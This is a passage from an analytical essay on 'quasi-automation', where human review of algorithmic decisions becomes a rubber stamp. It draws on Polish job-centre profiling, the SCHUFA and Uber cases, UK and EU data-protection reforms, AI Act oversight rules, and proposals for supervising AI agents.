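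These participants do well on Wagner's criteria. They worked in hiring or banking, saw all the information the AI used and were free to choose either applicant. They rejected the AI's advice almost half the time, yet it still pushed their choices overall in a discriminatory direction. This suggests that a high override rate does not prove independent judgement, and that independent judgement is not necessarily fair.

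The experiment is a limited model of a real office. The participants were professionals in hiring and lending, but their task was to guess who would be good at arithmetic, using short lists of characteristics and with only a few euros at stake. They were also paid for picking applicants who performed well, not for being fair. But real employers often create the same conflict between pay and fairness, and in interviews afterwards 13 of the participants generally put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which Wagner's list also lacks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but it would not remove a bonus that rewards something other than fairness.

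### Profiling job seekers in Poland

Poland's job centres are a real case of poor conditions for review. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. As Jędrzej Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the software gave points for details such as age, disability and time out of work, and for answers in an interview where staff had to choose from preset options. It placed 2 per cent in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

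The algorithm was supposed to advise the staff, who had the authority to change a profile. According to the EDPS, this authority often had little effect because advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system, which also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Wagner's criteria are useful for diagnosing these problems. The job centres fell short on time, qualification and information, and in some offices on agency too, even though a regulator reading the official rules would have concluded that a human made the decisions.

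Clerks working under the same rules behaved differently. Niklas writes that many treated the computer's answer as final, while others treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Whether the process was quasi-automated therefore depended partly on the clerk, and a single override rate for the whole country would hide those differences. It could also miss some of the discretion clerks used, because a clerk who chose interview answers that would lead to the desired profile would appear in the records as agreeing with the computer.

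A careful reviewer had plenty to correct. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the statistical model behind the profiles. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

Better working conditions would have helped advisers catch some of the resulting mistakes, but would not have enabled them to repair the formula or provide the help people needed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) note in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that in 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received active support, such as training. An adviser who corrected someone's profile might only have made them eligible for a programme with no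 places left. A later government withdrew the profiling after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards.

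## How law and regulators have taken up the idea

In 2019, the year he published his argument, Wagner told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons that people often rubber-stamp an algorithm's decision so that somebody can announce that a human made it. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he describes a process that looks automated except for "three to five seconds where somebody is looking over this", but he gives no source for the figure. He was also more definite about motives than in his article, telling the committee that the reason for the practice was "to evade different legal regulations and different human rights principles".

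Wagner used the Boeing 737 Max, two of which had recently crashed, as an example. He said that even if the pilots could override the automated system, it was an open question whether this gave them enough control of the aircraft. He thought the best decisions came from a good arrangement of people and machines. He wasn't asking for people to decide alone, since they often decide badly too.

Wagner credited the idea of meaningful intervention both to his own paper and to the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines, which makes his influence hard to trace. Lawmakers who later required meaningful human involvement may well have taken the phrase from the guidelines. Only a text that cites him or uses his term is good evidence of direct uptake.

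### Two texts that cite Wagner

In their editorial *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) cite Wagner's 2019 article for the point that human input must be more than rubber-stamping. The editorial introduces a collection of research articles, including the Groningen analysis of the PNR judgment. They ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and how much liability comes with the decision. These questions closely resemble several of the seven criteria. But the editorial doesn't use the word "quasi-automation", and Wagner citing his own article doesn't show that others have adopted the idea.

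The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the term "quasi-automation", citing Wagner, in its September 2025 report on human oversight. It applies the term to arrangements where "human decisions are made while influenced by system recommendations". The EDPS argues that a decision can be automated even if a human supervises the system. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the EDPS considers the process in effect automated.

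This is much wider than Wagner's definition, in which the person is only a rubber stamp. The EDPS's example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS does not suggest that they lacked the time to think or the authority to disagree.

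The wider meaning includes automation bias, a real problem that Wagner's definition leaves out. Observing that staff usually follow a system is also easier than proving they could not have done otherwise. But the wider term no longer distinguishes much, because software influences many decisions in banks and hospitals, including those of a doctor who reads a recommendation, checks it against the scan and agrees.

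The EDPS's practical advice is narrower, because it covers only cases where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. In those cases it wants a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it ran by itself and provide effective oversight, for example through an interface that prompts operators to think critically. This is close to Wagner's call to apply the rules for automation to quasi-automation, but it has no legal force. The EDPS states that its report offers no legal interpretation, so a loan applicant could not rely on the presumption to claim rights under Article 22.

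### When the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice had already reached a similar result in a different way. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

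On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The Court was worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

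Wagner would ask whether the loan officer had the time, information and authority to decide, while the Court asks how strongly the outcome depends on the score. If the bank nearly always followed the score, the score might count as the decision even if the officer had twenty minutes and the full file. The judgment may therefore cover cases that Wagner would not call quasi-automated. Heavy reliance on a score, like a low override rate, may only mean that the score is good. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

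In February 2025 the Court made it easier for people to find out how a score affected them, ruling that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must take its claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Rijo adds that three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

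A regulator has less to prove when no human took part in a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million because the company's software had blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026).

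On the Working Party's reading, a decision to deactivate a driver's account would still be solely automated if an employee approved it in three seconds. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber in April 2023, in a case brought by several drivers. It found that the company's human checks on deactivations were little more than symbolic.

### Britain widens the category and loosens the ban

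UK statute now distinguishes between real and token human involvement in decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

This widens the category on paper, but less so in practice. Older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, said in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that a solely automated process must have "no human involvement". Read literally, that would let an organisation avoid the rules by adding a token human step. But the ICO was already warning in 2019, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), that if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and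 could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated.

The Act also relaxed the rules for decisions in this category. An organisation used to need one of Article 22's exceptions to make significant decisions automatically. It may now generally do so if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

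| How the organisation decides | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A person really reviews each case | Outside the rules on automated decisions | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| A person rubber-stamps each case | Unlawful without an exception, if the regulator recognised the review as a formality | Generally lawful, with safeguards |
| No person takes part | Unlawful without an exception | Generally lawful, with safeguards |

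Stricter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity data. Organisations also cannot justify automated decisions under "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved purposes in the public interest.

Wagner wanted the law to treat a rubber-stamped decision as an automated one, and the UK now does. This protects people only as well as the rules on automated decisions do, and Parliament relaxed those rules in the same Act. A bank can now usually let software decide openly, so it has less reason to pretend that a person decided, and fake reviews may become rarer. But an applicant who proves that a review was fake may now get only an explanation and an appeal, whereas before she might have shown that the decision was unlawful.

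In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator set out what a human reviewer should do and have:

- Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
- Be able to influence the outcome.
- Have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
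- Take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these tests for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or merely entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the human took part.

The tests overlap with Wagner's criteria on qualification, information and agency, but they omit the first criterion on his list, how much time the reviewer has. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an HR manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The ICO doesn't specify how long the manager spends on the review, and a manager who approved 200 warnings in an hour could leave much the same record. The ICO's list is not exhaustive, so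 the regulator could still consider time, but an employer reading the list might not realise that they should consider it too.

The ICO found that many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, but its evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. This closely resembles what Wagner described, although the employers may have misunderstood their own processes rather than set out to evade the law.

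The ICO had still not finalised its guidance on AI and automated decisions by 13 November 2026, when it called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, regulations also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject.

The EU may loosen its own rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are lawful, and letting organisations use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package of data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had no position at that point, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the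 original Article 22 still applied.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring, recruitment and policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training, authority, and support", in the words of *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026).

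Those four requirements overlap with Wagner's criteria on qualification, agency and support, though there is no evidence that the EU took them from him. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Putting a loan officer at the end of the process therefore doesn't by itself let a bank avoid Article 14, though the bank might hope to avoid Article 22 that way.

The AI Act may require more of human overseers than people can manage. An article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises the Act for presuming that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities". It warns that oversight could become a formality when people monitor systems they do not fully understand or control.

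The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Credit-scoring software generally falls under the 2027 date.

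### Can people do what the law asks?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) challenges the assumption behind these rules. Green surveyed 41 policies and compared the human oversight they require with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations don't reliably help them. He also argued that such policies legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm it should have rejected.

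The EDPS's report illustrates the second problem with a case from outside government, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, the system's providers had assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations confidently.

Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its plans for human oversight. The public would then have a say, through a democratic process, before the agency could use the algorithm.

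Himmelreich (2026) argued more directly against human oversight in *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk at Simon Fraser University. He said that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most, and that those who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. If he is right, giving reviewers more authority could make their decisions worse. But his argument depends on good evidence that the AI is more accurate than the person, which is hard to get where people disagree about the right outcome.

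Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. The person might be meant to correct errors, step in during an emergency, protect the dignity of those affected, slow the process down or bear liability. Each role requires different conditions. In a passage the EDPS quotes, they also warn that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", where human bias undermines the algorithm's consistency and the algorithm's speed prevents people from making informed decisions.

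Wagner's criteria mostly suit someone who corrects errors. For a loan officer whose job is to listen to applicants and explain refusals, understanding the score matters more than how often she overrides it. A driver who must take over in an emergency mainly needs enough warning. Deciding on the person's role first would therefore show which of his criteria matter most.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, is even more pessimistic about the existing right. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) examines the reasons for such a right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the loop, and to give them better ways to contest automated decisions. Even so, in the Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, he responds to the British reform that removed the general right to a human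 decision by calling for alternative protections.

None of these arguments refutes Wagner's diagnosis, because he never claimed that a human's presence was enough to protect anyone. They do weaken his hope that organisations will fix the problem by giving reviewers more time, training and authority, since he does not show that this would make their decisions good enough. In the European experiment on hiring and lending, professionals discriminated even under fairly favourable conditions. Green's demand for evidence before deployment would usefully add to the seven criteria, and would allow for cases where oversight works, as it may in the passenger information units.

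Wagner's other remedy, treating token review as automation, would matter more if Green is right, because more reviews would be token. But one of the main safeguards for an automated decision is a later human review, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention. That review may also work poorly if people are bad at reviewing decisions beforehand.

The later reviewer has some advantages, because she probably sees fewer cases and the applicant can point out a mistake or send a payslip that the software never processed. But Wagner's criteria apply to the appeal as much as to the original decision.

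### Why approval is not oversight

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why a person can approve every decision without overseeing the system. They distinguish two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce a decision without her, she is a "gate", or a human in the loop. If it continues by default but she could intervene, she is a "switch", or a human on the loop.

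Baum and Laux define an overseer as a switch who is also prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The hypothetical loan officer with fifteen seconds is only a gate. No letter goes out until she clicks, but her click doesn't help anyone notice or correct a mistake. The driver of a partly self-driving car is a switch, though she may not have time to intervene, which explains why she fits awkwardly into Wagner's definition of a rubber stamp.

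One person can be both a gate and an overseer, but the roles conflict. Someone whose job is to keep applications moving may find it hard to question the software. Baum and Laux suggest adding independent oversight at another level of the organisation. At the bank, a second person might look for patterns across thousands of refusals and have the power to suspend the system.

They also argue that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the wording of Article 22 seems to require only that a human be present. The difference is smaller in practice, since the Working Party interpreted Article 22 as requiring meaningful human involvement. But Article 14 still has the advantage of saying explicitly that oversight must be effective.

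### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, which makes it even less practical for a person to approve every action. If an agent took 400 actions an hour and requested permission for each one, its supervisor would have nine seconds per request, less than the loan officer had for each application.

Baum and Laux think agents may act too quickly, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to oversee them by reacting to what they do. They suggest "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets limits on the agent's actions in advance, checks how the agent behaves and revises the limits. They are still developing the proposal and do not test it.

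Anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits in advance, would not count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance, because nobody would review each decision before it took effect. If a landlord let a software agent assess and reject tenants within limits set a month earlier, the rejections would still be solely automated. This would generally be lawful in Britain with safeguards, but in the EU the landlord would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

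The ICO began collecting evidence on AI agents in October 2026. Its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). In its November report on advertising, the ICO added that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent run a campaign.

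There is less agreement about which company should be responsible. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that, because failures are often outside an individual supervisor's control, the law should assign responsibility according to how the system and the job were set up, and avoid making the supervisor a scapegoat.
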